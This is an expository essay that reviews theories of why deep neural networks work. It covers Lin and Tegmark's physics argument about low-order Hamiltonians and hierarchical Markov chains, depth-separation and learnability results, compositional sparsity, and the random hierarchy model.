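The voice is a difficult case because its pitch comes from the vocal cords, which the microphone does not record. The complete system of cords, throat and air may well have a local, low-order Hamiltonian, but a description that leaves out some of the variables can lose this simplicity.

A small example shows how. Four switches s₁ to s₄ can each be +1 or −1. They do not interact with one another, only with a fifth switch h, and the Hamiltonian is −h(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄). Every term is a product of two variables. Now hide the fifth switch. Adding up the probabilities for its two settings leaves, apart from a constant,

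H = −ln cosh(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄).

As a polynomial, this contains the product of every pair of visible switches, each with coefficient −0.41, and the product of all four, with coefficient 0.25. Hiding one variable has doubled the degree from two to four and made every visible switch interact with every other.

Scrambling the variables can do similar damage. Shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same random way leaves the Hamiltonian with as many non-zero coefficients as before, but they no longer link neighbouring pixels, so a network that processes small patches will not capture them. Replacing each pixel with a random weighted sum of all the others keeps a quadratic Hamiltonian quadratic, but makes nearly all of its 500 billion coefficients non-zero. Encryption goes further because it is designed to make data look random.

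In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) doubt that low-order Hamiltonians explain much about photographs, which have many hidden variables, such as the shapes of objects and the positions of lamps. They agree with Lin and colleagues that the structure of the world matters, but they ask why functions familiar from physics should help to recognise dogs. They argue that correlations between pairs of pixels can indicate whether two pixels belong to the same object, but telling a dog from a cat requires correlations among many pixels at once. They also cite photographs that the physicists Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took in a New Jersey park, in which the contrast has many more extreme values than a bell curve allows.

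This evidence rules out a purely quadratic Hamiltonian for the pixels' contrast, since that would produce bell curves. It is less of a problem for the wider argument, because a simple Hamiltonian can generate complicated correlations. In the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, the Hamiltonian contains only products of two neighbouring switches, yet correlations among four or more switches do not reduce to those between pairs. Batterman and Woodward infer from the complicated correlations that networks probably compute complicated functions, but this does not follow. Still, Lin and colleagues do not write down a simple Hamiltonian for cats, so their claim about photographs remains an extrapolation.

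Later work has come closer for some kinds of image. *Hierarchic Flows to Estimate and Sample High-dimensional Probabilities* (2024) describes an energy model whose variables are derived from wavelet coefficients, each of which measures how much an image varies at a particular place and scale. Variables interact only if they are close in position, whether their scales are the same or different. The number of parameters grows with the cube of the logarithm of the number of pixels, or about 8,000 times a constant for a megapixel image. Using these variables instead of pixels therefore recovers locality. But the model assumes that the statistics are the same all over the image and that there are no oscillating patterns, so it suits images of clouds better than portraits.

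Lin and colleagues seem to have become more cautious. In the abstract of their 2016 draft, they wrote that the success of deep learning "depends" on physics as well as mathematics. They changed this to "could depend" in the published abstract, but left "depends" in the introduction and the conclusions. The softer wording fits the evidence better, because they prove the results about softmax and multiplication but support the link from physical law to everyday data only with examples and plausible reasons.

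Even a complete proof of that link would leave out training, which Lin and colleagues set aside, and a solution with few parameters is useful only if training finds it. *Precision Machine Learning* (Michaud, Liu and Tegmark, 2022) tested this on simple formulas by comparing ReLU networks with a method that joins the data points with straight lines or flat triangles, using the same number of parameters for both. With one input variable, a ReLU network can reproduce the zigzag line exactly, using one hidden unit per corner. The trained networks were still less accurate, and Michaud and colleagues attribute the whole shortfall to training. The simpler method was also more accurate on two-variable problems, including multiplication, z = xy. With more variables, the networks were often more accurate, apparently because they exploited the way a long formula breaks down into short steps.

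## Why might deep networks suit a world built in levels?

The argument so far doesn't require deep networks, because a Hamiltonian made of small local products needs only a few layers. Lin and colleagues explain the success of deep networks separately, by looking at how data are generated. The world has levels, from particles and atoms up to planets and galaxies, and complicated things usually arise through a sequence of simpler steps. Lin and colleagues argue that a network with many layers can retrace those steps.

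### Data as the end of a chain

Their model is a Markov chain, a sequence of random stages y₀ → y₁ → … → yₙ in which each stage depends only on the one before it. If the list pᵢ gives the probability of every possible state at stage i, then

pᵢ = Mᵢpᵢ₋₁, and so pₙ = Mₙ…M₂M₁p₀,

where the table Mᵢ holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state. The first stage, y₀, is what we want to know, and the last, yₙ, is the data.

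One of their examples comes from cosmology. About ten numbers, such as the density of dark matter, describe the universe. They determine a power spectrum of some 10⁴ numbers, which describes how strongly the density of the early universe varied at each scale. The spectrum and chance together produce a particular pattern of microwave radiation across the sky (10⁸ numbers). Radio noise from our own galaxy mixes with this pattern to give sky maps at several frequencies (10⁹ numbers). A satellite then scans the sky, adding its own noise, and records 10¹² numbers. These sizes are for the Planck satellite.

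The other example, which they call deliberately contrived, is a program that makes pictures of pets. A single bit determines whether the pet is a cat or a dog. The program then randomly chooses colouring, body shape and posture to suit the species. It uses ray tracing to turn these into a flat picture, shifts and scales the picture by random amounts, and pastes in a random background.

This helps to explain the swindle, because the program is short even though a full table of probabilities for its pictures would be too large to store. Similarly, the instruction to draw a cute kitten is only a few words long, but a group of artists will respond with a huge variety of pictures. Lin and colleagues argue that the 32 parameters of the standard model of particle physics fix the probability of every image of a galaxy, because they specify how hydrogen turns into galaxies. That is true at most in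 principle. A process with few parameters can still take an enormous number of operations, and a network needs neurons to carry them out.

Calling data a Markov chain also rules out very little, because in classical physics the present state always determines what comes next if "state" includes everything relevant. Lin and colleagues concede that such a description may be inefficient. The substantial claim is that, for data people care about, the chain is short and its steps are simple.

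### Undoing the chain one step at a time

A classifier has to work backwards from the picture to the species, and most of the picture is irrelevant to that task. Statisticians call a summary T(x) of the data x a sufficient statistic for y if it keeps all the information in x about y, so that P(y|x) = P(y|T(x)). A *minimal* sufficient statistic is the most compressed such summary, meaning that it can be computed from any other sufficient statistic.

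Suppose someone picks either a fair coin or one that lands heads 80% of the time, and tosses it 100 times. Three clerks each write down every result, giving 300 entries, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. Inferring the tosses requires only the number of clerks who wrote "heads" for each one, which is 100 counts between 0 and 3. Inferring which coin was picked requires only a single number calculated from those counts, the probability that the coin is fair. The first summary corrects for the clerks' errors as far as possible, and the second works back from the tosses to the coin.

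Lin and colleagues prove that this works for every Markov chain. Let Tᵢ be the minimal sufficient statistic for stage i, given the final data yₙ. Then there is a function fᵢ such that Tᵢ = fᵢ(Tᵢ₊₁). The proof starts from

P(yᵢ|yₙ) = Σ P(yᵢ|yᵢ₊₁) P(yᵢ₊₁|yₙ),

where the sum runs over all possible states yᵢ₊₁. The first factor does not mention yₙ because, once we know stage i+1, the later stages reveal nothing more about stage i. The second factor depends on the data only through Tᵢ₊₁, by the definition of a sufficient statistic. The whole sum therefore depends on the data only through Tᵢ₊₁, which makes Tᵢ₊₁ sufficient for stage i as well. Since one can compute a minimal statistic from any sufficient one, Tᵢ is a function of Tᵢ₊₁.

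Applying this repeatedly gives P(y₀|yₙ) = f₀(f₁(f₂(…))), with the data innermost. The classifier has to learn a composition of simpler functions, each applied to the output of the one before, with about one function for each step of the chain. A deep network could give each function a few layers.

The theorem doesn't show that each fᵢ is simpler, though; that is an assumption. It holds for every chain and doesn't limit how much computation any fᵢ takes, and the sum in the proof can run over astronomically many states. A cipher is also a chain of simple steps, but its designers choose them so that undoing them without the key takes a great deal of computation.

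Lin and colleagues acknowledge that minimal sufficient statistics are often hard to calculate, but point out that nearly sufficient ones may be good enough. In cosmology, researchers have found efficient methods for every step of the analysis. Turning raw data into maps takes time proportional to n, the number of inputs to the step, and the next three steps take time proportional to n^(3/2), n² and n³. The n³ step has the smallest input, the 10⁴ numbers of the power spectrum, so it takes about 10¹² operations, ignoring constant factors. Cubing the 10¹² raw measurements would give 10³⁶. But cosmologists designed these methods by hand, so the example doesn't show that a network would discover them.

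### The cost of flattening

A network with one hidden layer can also approximate a compositional function, by the universal approximation theorem, but it may have to be much larger. Lin and colleagues define the flattening cost as the factor by which the number of neurons or connections must grow when we rebuild a network with fewer layers. A no-flattening theorem states that this factor is greater than 1 for some function.

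Even a linear network, which only takes weighted sums, can need far more connections if it has just one layer. The Fourier transform converts n samples of a sound into the strengths of n frequencies. Every output depends on every sample, so a single layer needs n² connections. The fast Fourier transform gets the same answer by combining numbers in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on for log₂ n rounds. Each round is a layer with 2n connections. For 1,024 samples, ten layers use 20,480 connections in total, compared with 1,048,576 for a single layer.

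Compression is a simpler case in which an extra layer can save connections. If 1,000 outputs depend on 1,000 inputs only through ten weighted sums, a network that computes those sums first needs 20,000 connections, instead of the million needed to connect every input directly to every output.

For nonlinear networks, the central example is the product of n numbers. The four-neuron gate from the previous section multiplies two numbers, so a deep network can multiply 32 numbers with a tree of gates: 16 in the first layer, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. These 31 gates use 124 neurons. (The paper prints 160 for the deep network, apparently through a slip in arithmetic.)

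A single hidden layer can use the formula

x₁x₂…xₙ ≈ (1/(2ⁿσₙ)) Σ s₁s₂…sₙ σ(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ),

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1, the sum covers all 2ⁿ choices of signs, and σₙ is the nth derivative of σ at zero. With σ(t) = eᵗ, the right-hand side equals sinh x₁ × sinh x₂ × … × sinh xₙ, and sinh x is very close to x when x is small. Each choice of signs takes one neuron, so 32 numbers need 2³² = 4,294,967,296 neurons.

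Rolnick and Tegmark prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ neurons to multiply n variables. Their proof uses the partial derivatives of the product. Counting the product itself, there are 2ⁿ of these, one for each subset of the variables. None is a weighted sum of the others, and the hidden layer needs at least one neuron for each.

The theorem applies only when the error must become arbitrarily small with a fixed number of neurons. If all 32 inputs lie between −1/2 and 1/2, their product is always within 0.00000000024 of zero, so a network with no hidden neurons that always outputs zero is accurate enough for almost any purpose.

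The inputs must also be real numbers that can vary continuously. If every input is +1 or −1, the product is a parity: it is 1 when the number of −1s is even and −1 when it is odd. One hidden layer of n units can compute this. Let unit k output uₖ = 1 if at least k inputs are −1, and 0 otherwise. Then

1 − 2u₁ + 2u₂ − 2u₃ + …

is the product. So 32 units give the right answer for all 4,294,967,296 possible inputs.

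Rolnick and Tegmark also asked how much depth it takes to avoid the exponential cost. With k hidden layers, one can multiply the inputs in groups, then multiply the results in groups, and so on. They show that the number of neurons this takes grows no faster than

n^((k−1)/k) × 2^(n^(1/k)),

up to a constant factor. The exponent falls from n with one hidden layer to √n with two and the cube root of n with three. If all the groups in a layer have the same size, the cheapest arrangements for 32 numbers are as follows:

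| Hidden layers | Group sizes, layer by layer | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | 384 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 4 | 144 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 128 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 124 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the second hidden layer, but later layers matter more for larger products. As a rule of thumb, Rolnick and Tegmark suggest that a network with n inputs should have at least log₁₀ n layers to keep each layer to about a thousand neurons or fewer. For a million inputs, that means at least six layers. The rule relies on their grouping method being close to the best possible, which they conjecture but do not prove.

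These results give depth little advantage for the Hamiltonians in the first half of the physics argument, which have degree 2 to 4. A product of four variables takes 16 neurons in one hidden layer and 12 in two. For depth to help much, the chain of steps has to provide the high degrees. Composing functions multiplies their degrees, so ten quadratic steps in a row can produce a polynomial of degree 1,024. Rolnick and Tegmark show that x¹⁰²⁴ needs 1,025 neurons in one hidden layer, whereas ten layers that each square their input need three neurons apiece. But nobody has shown that undoing the steps behind a photograph takes polynomials of this kind, and Lin and colleagues cite experiments on image classification in which deeper networks were not better.

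### Is a deep network doing renormalisation?

Physicists use a method called renormalisation to discard detail one level at a time. In the Ising model of a magnet, they might replace each 2 × 2 block of switches with a single switch that represents the block. The coarser system has a Hamiltonian of the same form with different coefficients, and they can repeat the procedure. Features that grow in importance as they repeat it are called relevant, and those that fade are called irrelevant.

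A line of switches is simple enough to treat exactly. Let J be the strength with which neighbours tend to align. Averaging over every second switch leaves half as many, and their new strength J′ satisfies tanh J′ = tanh² J. Starting from J = 1, four rounds give 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01, so at large enough scales the switches behave almost independently.

In *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, Mehta and Schwab (2014) argued that some deep networks do the same thing. They considered restricted Boltzmann machines, in which an energy E(v, h) links visible switches v, which represent the data, to hidden switches h. Training adjusts the energy until the visible switches reproduce the statistics of unlabelled data. The hidden switches can then serve as data for another machine on top. In the physicist Leo Kadanoff's version of renormalisation, a function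 T(v, h) links the original switches to the coarser ones. Mehta and Schwab set T = H − E, where H is the Hamiltonian of the data, and showed that the hidden switches then have the same Hamiltonian in both descriptions.

Lin and colleagues objected that renormalisation has little to do with learning from unlabelled data. Kadanoff's method chooses T so that the coarse system has the same free energy as the original. They constructed a case in which the free energies match exactly but the probabilities of the visible states do not. This is possible because the free energy is a single number, which many different probability distributions can share.

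Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that they had never claimed otherwise. Their mapping relies on the stricter trace condition, which requires the sum of e^(T(v,h)) over all hidden states to equal 1 for every v. This keeps the probabilities of the visible states the same, and the supposed counterexample violates the condition. They admitted that a misprint in their 2014 paper, an "if and only if" that should have gone in one direction only, may have caused the misunderstanding. They chose not to respond to the other criticisms.

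In the published version of their paper, Lin and colleagues accepted the clarification but not the conclusion. Two systems that do not interact can satisfy the trace condition, so by that standard a cat could count as a renormalised dog. To renormalise a system, physicists first decide which large-scale quantities they care about, such as total magnetisation. Labels specify which quantities matter in a way that unlabelled data do not, so Lin and colleagues regard renormalisation as a special case of supervised learning.

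Schwab and Mehta are right about the counterexample, but the wider criticism still holds. They note that their mapping applies to any Boltzmann machine, whatever the form of its energy. A mapping that general can't show that a trained network keeps the large-scale features and discards the small ones. There is less disagreement about classifiers, since they agree that in supervised learning the task determines which features are relevant.

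### Functions that deep networks can express but not learn

The flattening results concern the smallest network that can represent a function, but training may not find that network. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies this problem with fractals, which have levels by construction. One example is the Cantor set, made by removing the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. The network has to tell points in the remaining pieces from points in the gaps.

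A deep network can use a couple of layers to fold the line so that the two halves of the fractal lie on top of each other, and the next layers can then treat both halves at once. A network with 81 layers, each ten units wide, can separate the pieces left after 40 rounds of removal from the gaps. A network with a single hidden layer needs about a trillion ReLU units to do the same, because its output has to rise and fall again for each of the 2⁴⁰ pieces.

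Whether training succeeds depends on where the examples from the gaps lie. Suppose they all come from the tiny gaps of the last round. Just before that round, the remaining pieces cover less than a millionth of the line. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight segments, and when its weights are random, the corners between segments will almost certainly miss all of these pieces. The function is then a straight line on each piece. Because the gap is exactly in the middle of the piece, tilting the line helps on one side as much as it hurts on the other. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the gradient is exactly zero with high probability. By their bound, the probability is at least 99% for the 81-layer network. Gradient descent then leaves the weights unchanged, and the error stays at 50%. Random batches would change the weights, but the loss landscape is so flat that these changes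 are very unlikely to lead to a useful solution.

The outcome is different if the examples are spread over large and small gaps. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on a two-dimensional Cantor set with five levels, using 50,000 examples. When the gaps at every level had equal weight, deeper networks did better than shallower ones with the same number of parameters, and a wide enough five-layer network made almost no errors. Accuracy dropped sharply as they shifted the weight towards the finest gaps, though on another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, the shift made no difference to networks that were wide enough. They conjectured that if a shallow network can barely beat chance on a problem, gradient-based training of a deep one will fail.

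Two years later, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. Their main example divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2ⁿ equal stripes, labelled alternately +1 and −1. A network with n layers can produce the stripes by repeatedly folding the interval in half. Shallow networks of reasonable width can't do noticeably better than guessing.

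Gradient descent fails on this problem even in the deep network that could solve it. At the start of training, adjusting any weight slightly changes the output by an amount that varies slowly across the interval. With n = 20 there are over a million stripes, so the change is almost the same on a +1 stripe as on the −1 stripe beside it. The effects on the loss nearly cancel, which makes the gradient exponentially small in n. More generally, Malach and colleagues show that gradient descent on a deep network can learn a function only if some network with two hidden layers can approximate it at least slightly better than a trivial guess. They prove a related result for parity functions.

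The theorem assumes smooth units, a fixed number of inputs, and a gradient computed exactly over all possible inputs. Real training uses random batches, and Malach and colleagues cite a proof that SGD with one example at a time can in principle carry out any efficient learning algorithm. The proof does not mean ordinary networks will do this, but it makes an equally general impossibility result for SGD much harder to obtain. The theorem also does not cover some of the best-known functions that favour three layers over two, because shallow networks seem to approximate them roughly.

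Depth helps a trained network most when a shallow one can already learn part of the task. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz observe that on real data, shallow networks often do well and deeper ones do better. A world built in levels would suit deep learning if its coarse levels carry useful information on their own, as a cat's outline does even without the whiskers.

An experiment by Rolnick and Tegmark probably benefited from the same effect. They trained networks of many shapes to multiply 20 numbers, and found that the width needed fell quickly with each added layer, much as their formula predicts. They drew the numbers from between 0 and 2 to keep the products manageable. In that range, a larger value of any one input means a larger product on average, so even a crude shallow function beats a constant guess. Had they drawn the numbers from between −1 and 1, the average product would have been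 zero whatever the values of any 19 inputs, and a network that used only some of the inputs could not have beaten a constant guess. A deep network of the same size can express the product in both cases, but the second would probably be much harder to learn.

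## Is physics the true source of the structure in real data?

Lin and colleagues could be right about the laws of physics but wrong about why deep learning works. Networks handle photographs and sound recordings, which come fairly directly from physical processes, but they also handle contracts and computer programs, which do not. Some researchers therefore trace the structure in real data to computation, because any function that a computer can evaluate in a reasonable time breaks down into small steps. Others trace it to people, who choose the tasks.

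### Sparse laws and local observers

In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, Roberts (2021) gives a bolder version of the physics account than the one in the previous two sections, applying the no-free-lunch theorem to physicists. Among N particles there are about 2ᴺ possible interactions, roughly one for every subset. If each had its own unrelated strength, physicists would need about as many experiments to measure the strengths as there are experiments to predict, and their theory would be a lookup table. Roberts argues that a useful theory has to be sparse, with far fewer parameters than the experiments it describes. For 100 particles on a square grid, the restrictions that Lin and colleagues apply to sound (low order, locality and symmetry) cut the number of parameters from about 10³⁰ to 1.

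Roberts adds a reason why people find sparse laws. People and their instruments occupy small regions and can compare only a few things at once. An experiment that correlated a large share of a system's particles would be impractical, and its result would look like noise to us. The experiments that we can perform and understand are therefore the ones that sparse laws describe. The strongest version of the argument, which Roberts calls speculative, is that local observers could not exist without sparse laws.

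Roberts's argument fills a gap, since Lin and colleagues do not explain why the questions people ask about the world should be among the easy ones. It also weakens the claim that physics is the only source of the structure, because it attributes some of the simplicity to the observer. Roberts admits that it is still unclear how the argument applies to machine learning. A network that reads a file can access every part of it at once, so it is not a local observer in this sense.

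### Functions that a computer can evaluate

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, start from the function and not from the data. Their standard example has eight inputs:

f = h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈))).

The function depends on all eight inputs, but each piece takes only two. If each piece has m bounded derivatives, a deep network laid out in the same way can approximate a function of n inputs to within an error ε using about (n − 1)ε^(−2/m) units. A network with one hidden layer needs about ε^(−n/m) units to do this for all equally smooth functions of n variables. For m = 1 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the deep network needs 700 units for eight inputs and the shallow one needs 100 million. For a thousand inputs, the deep network needs about 100,000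 units and the shallow one needs 10^1,000. This exponential growth with the number of inputs is called the curse of dimensionality. The deep network avoids it because its exponent depends on the number of inputs to each piece, not the total number of inputs.

Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, call a function compositionally sparse if it can be composed of pieces that each take at most a fixed number of inputs, and if the number of pieces grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs to the whole function. They argue that every function of bits that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has this property, as does every such function of real numbers that does not change too abruptly.

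Poggio (2025) gives a short proof in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, which lists the language model GPT-5 as a co-author. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, by fixed rules. A cell's content after one step depends only on what was in that cell and its two neighbours before the step, including whether the machine was there and what state it was in. Drawing a row of cells for every step therefore gives a diagram in which each cell is a node with at most three inputs. A computation of 1,000 steps needs at most about a million nodes. Replacing each node with a small group of neurons turns the diagram into a deep network.

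Unlike the argument from physics, this one does not depend on where the data come from, so it covers translation and the game of Go as easily as photographs. But it covers too much. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) defend compositional sparsity in *Position* but acknowledge a 1986 result by the cryptographers Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. If some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as nearly all cryptographers assume, then no efficient method can learn certain small circuits from examples, even though those circuits are compositionally sparse. A table of random labels for 50,000 photographs is also compositionally sparse, since a computer can look up an entry quickly. The theorem explains why a network of reasonable size can represent a useful function, but it also applies to nearly everything a network could memorise.

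Danhofer and colleagues respond that training data often reveal the steps. They derive a corollary that a network can learn any efficiently computable function if it has training examples for each of the small pieces. Text supplies some of these examples because it contains many worked calculations and written-out arguments. They also cite a study in which the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, represented "Texas" internally before arriving at "Austin". This makes the account more plausible for text, but the explanation now depends on the data revealing the steps, which computability alone does not guarantee.

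In *A Perspective*, Poggio (2026) makes a testable prediction about a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position in a text separately. Each unit should need only a fixed number of non-zero weights, however wide the layer is. He cites reports that large language models can lose up to 99% of their weights in some cases without much harm. This is weak support, because keeping 1% of the weights leaves 41 of 4,096 connections but 164 of 16,384, whereas the prediction is that the number stays the same. The prediction also doesn't follow from the theorem, which shows only that *some* sparse network computes the function. Poggio concedes in the same article that a trained network need not have this structure.

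The definition of compositional sparsity is broad enough to cover the path of a mass under the gravity of several others, provided the number of computing steps stays reasonable. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024), a paper from outside the field, gives this path as a physical case where compositional sparsity fails, because the path depends on all the masses together. But gravity acts between pairs. Ten masses have 45 pairs, and a computer can work out each pair's force, add the forces two at a time, move every mass a little and repeat. The result is a long composition of small pieces, which the definition allows. The objection would hold only if the definition set a stricter limit on the number of pieces.

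Poggio points out in a 2026 article that some physical systems may take exponential time to simulate, even if a computer can simulate them in principle. If such systems exist, a physical origin does not guarantee compositional sparsity.

### The tasks people choose

Poggio and colleagues also object to the physics account more directly. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead, each cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. Yet with the right starting pattern, the game can carry out any computation. Local rules by themselves therefore don't limit how complicated the results can be. Poggio and colleagues add that simulating a computation this way may be very inefficient, so Lin and colleagues could reply that the processes behind everyday data are both local and short.

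They also think it is misleading to call an image compositional, because only a function of the image can be compositional. Whether a photograph contains a cat and whether it contains an even number of bright pixels are both questions about the same scene, but the second would be very hard for a network to learn, and nobody asks it. Lin and colleagues can reply that their model treats the label as an early cause of the picture, and a count of bright pixels doesn't cause anything. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why people mostly ask about causes.

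Poggio and colleagues conjecture that the answer lies in the brain. A neuron has many connections, but not enough to pool information from every part of the visual field, so the brain has to work in local steps arranged in levels. Animals with such brains survived because local methods solved enough of the problems that mattered to them. The same wiring shaped human language and the questions people find natural. On this view, convolutional networks do well on human tasks because they are wired somewhat like the brains that set those tasks. Poggio and colleagues say that neither the arguments from physics nor those from neuroscience are rigorous yet.

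Mathematics has a version of the same idea. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked why people can find proofs, given that the general problem is intractable even for proofs of limited length. He suspects that the statements mathematicians care about are much easier to prove than true statements in general, because they share some property. Poggio and Fraser propose that a statement belongs to this group only if a sparse chain of steps leads to it from known results.

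Selection by brains does not easily explain why networks succeed at tasks that no animal ever faced. Poggio and Fraser list protein folding, where the task is to predict the shape that a chain of amino acids folds into, among the successes of deep learning. Our ancestors never needed to do this, and people can't do it by looking. But folding is a physical process in which forces act mostly at short range, so physics explains this case better. A looser kind of selection, in which researchers publish on the problems where networks turn out to work, could explain almost any list of successes, so it is hard to refute.

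### Text, code and mathematics

Soon after the 2016 draft by Lin and Tegmark attracted press coverage, Goertzel (2016), in *In What Sense Does Deep Learning Reflect the Laws of Physics?*, replied that the idea was valid but more limited and less original than reported. He had made a similar point a few years earlier. His version says that a system with limited resources does best at reaching its goals if its internal structure mirrors the regular structure of its world, and he had used hierarchy as an example. He assumed that others had said it before him. (The mathematics of the two versions differs, and his contains nothing like the four-neuron multiplication gate.)

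Goertzel's more relevant criticism is that living things and societies organise themselves in complicated ways, so many of the patterns people care about lack the symmetry and locality of physical law. He thought this explained why the deep networks of the time did best on sensory data, which physical law shapes more directly than it shapes what minds and societies construct.

As a forecast, this has held up poorly, since networks now write working software and prove new theorems. In a 2026 article, Poggio almost reverses Goertzel's ordering. He suggests that language and reasoning break down into parts more cleanly than moods, drives and the regulation of the body, and so may be easier for computers. Networks can also succeed on data that isn't about the world. Shai and colleagues' transformers learned to track five processes separately, although those processes represented nothing in nature.

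Lin and colleagues extend their explanation to human-made data by arguing that such data resemble the natural data that inspired them. This works for a drawing of a cat, which has edges, parts and an outline for the same reasons that a photograph does. It also works for some of what a text is about, since descriptions of kitchens mention stoves more often than glaciers. It works much less well for the form of a text. A program may define a variable on its first line and use it a thousand lines later, and every opening bracket needs a closing one, but these rules do not imitate anything in a natural scene.

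Encryption is an even harder case for this answer. An encrypted photograph has an entirely physical history, yet a network without the key can learn nothing useful from it. Besides inheriting content from nature, the data must therefore keep their structure in a form that a network can use. The answer does not explain why grammar or programming languages should do so.

The other accounts do offer reasons. Poggio and Fraser point out that each word in a sentence usually depends on only a few of the earlier ones. To complete "The red apple fell from the …", a reader mainly needs "apple", "fell" and "from". Each line of a proof also usually follows from a handful of earlier statements. They conjecture that transformers exploit this through attention, which picks out a few relevant words from a long text. This is the sparsity Roberts describes, with few variables interacting at a time, but those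 variables need not be close together. Limits on human memory and attention would explain this sparsity at least as well as the laws of physics, since writers need readers who can follow them.

### A task with known levels

These accounts are hard to test on photographs or text because nobody knows exactly what structure such data have. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) therefore built an artificial task, the random hierarchy model, whose structure they control completely. It works like a small grammar. Any of m different pairs of high-level features can stand for a class, any of m pairs of lower-level features can stand for each of those features, and so on for L levels. They call these alternative pairs synonyms. They choose the rules at random, but never let one pair stand for two different things. The network receives only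 the lowest-level features and has to predict the class.

With three levels, the bottom row has 2³ = 8 features. With 8 classes and 8 synonyms, there are 8 ways to expand the class, 8² ways to expand the resulting pair and 8⁴ ways to expand the four features below. That makes 8⁷ rows per class and 8⁸ = 16,777,216 in all. If the vocabulary also has 8 features at each level, these are all the possible rows.

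Most other assumptions that might help a learner do not hold in this design. The inputs do not lie on a low-dimensional surface, because every combination occurs. The task is not smooth, because changing one feature can change the class. The label also depends on all eight positions.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks learn the task from about n_c × mᴸ examples, where n_c is the number of classes. They count a task as learned when the error falls below a tenth of what guessing would give, which is 8.75% for eight classes. In this case the formula gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or one out of every 4,096 possible inputs. The advantage grows quickly with the number of levels:

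| Levels | Features in the input | Examples needed, by the formula | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 281,474,976,710,656 |

The formula holds for convolutional networks whose layout matches the grammar, and Cagnetta and colleagues report similar results for deep fully connected networks. Networks with a single hidden layer did far worse. On tasks with two levels, they needed a fixed share of all possible inputs just to reduce the error to 70% of the error rate of random guessing.

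A counting argument explains the formula. Two bottom-level pairs that are synonyms occur equally often with any given class, while two that are not synonyms usually differ. A learner with enough examples can therefore find the synonyms by counting. In the three-level case, 8³ = 512 routes lead from a class down to the pair in a given position. These routes are spread over 64 possible pairs, so each pair gets 8 on average. Because the rules are random, the number varies by about √8, or 35% of the average. In a training set of P examples, each combination of class and pair occurs about P/512 times, and chance makes this count vary by a fraction √(512/P). At P = 4,096 that is also 35%. With fewer examples, chance variation hides the differences that distinguish synonyms from other pairs.

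The networks seem to find the synonyms. Cagnetta and colleagues swapped pairs for their synonyms and measured how much the hidden layers' output changed. The change became small at about the number of training examples the network needed to learn the task. Deep networks whose training left their internal features nearly fixed did not get this benefit, even when their layout matched the grammar.

Cagnetta and colleagues then chose the rules so that every pair occurred equally often with every class. Deep networks now did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, especially when the vocabulary had more than two features. Yet the task has the same levels as before, and a program given the rules can solve it just as fast. This is a serious problem for any account in which levels or fast computation are enough for learning. As with the fractals of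 Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, the network also needs partial clues at an early stage.

The original version of the task supports half of the physics argument. It generates data from a label through a chain of simple random steps, as in the model of Lin and colleagues, and a deep network learns to reverse those steps. But nothing in the task resembles a physical law, so physics is at most one way of producing such chains.

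It is less clear how closely real data resemble the model. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms. The formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to the number modern networks need. They chose values that seemed reasonable, so the comparison is only a rough check.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) provides better evidence. The thesis extends the approach to diffusion models, which generate images or text by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Favero reports that these models can learn a grammar of this kind from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with input size. The theory also predicts a phase transition, an abrupt change at a certain point in the generating process, and Favero found one in experiments on both images and text. There would be little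 reason to expect the same transition in both if images had levels because of physics and text had none. The result favours a shared hierarchical structure, but it can't show whether the structure in text comes from the world, the brain or the demands of communication.

Poggio interprets diffusion models as further examples of compositional sparsity, with each denoising step as one of the small pieces. This seems premature, because a single step takes the entire noisy image as input and so is a small piece only if it can itself be broken down further.

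### Rearranging the features

Locality can also be tested by itself. Poggio and colleagues trained two five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one with the same weights at every position and one with separate weights for each. Both clearly outperformed fully connected networks. The researchers conclude that most of the advantage comes from local connections at every level rather than from shared weights. In the physics account, this means that locality matters more here than the assumption that the laws are the same everywhere.

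*What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (Alexander, De La Vega et al., 2023) gives an exact criterion for when local connections suit the data. The criterion uses entanglement, a quantity from physics that measures how strongly two parts of a system depend on each other. The paper borrows only the mathematics, so no quantum effects are involved.

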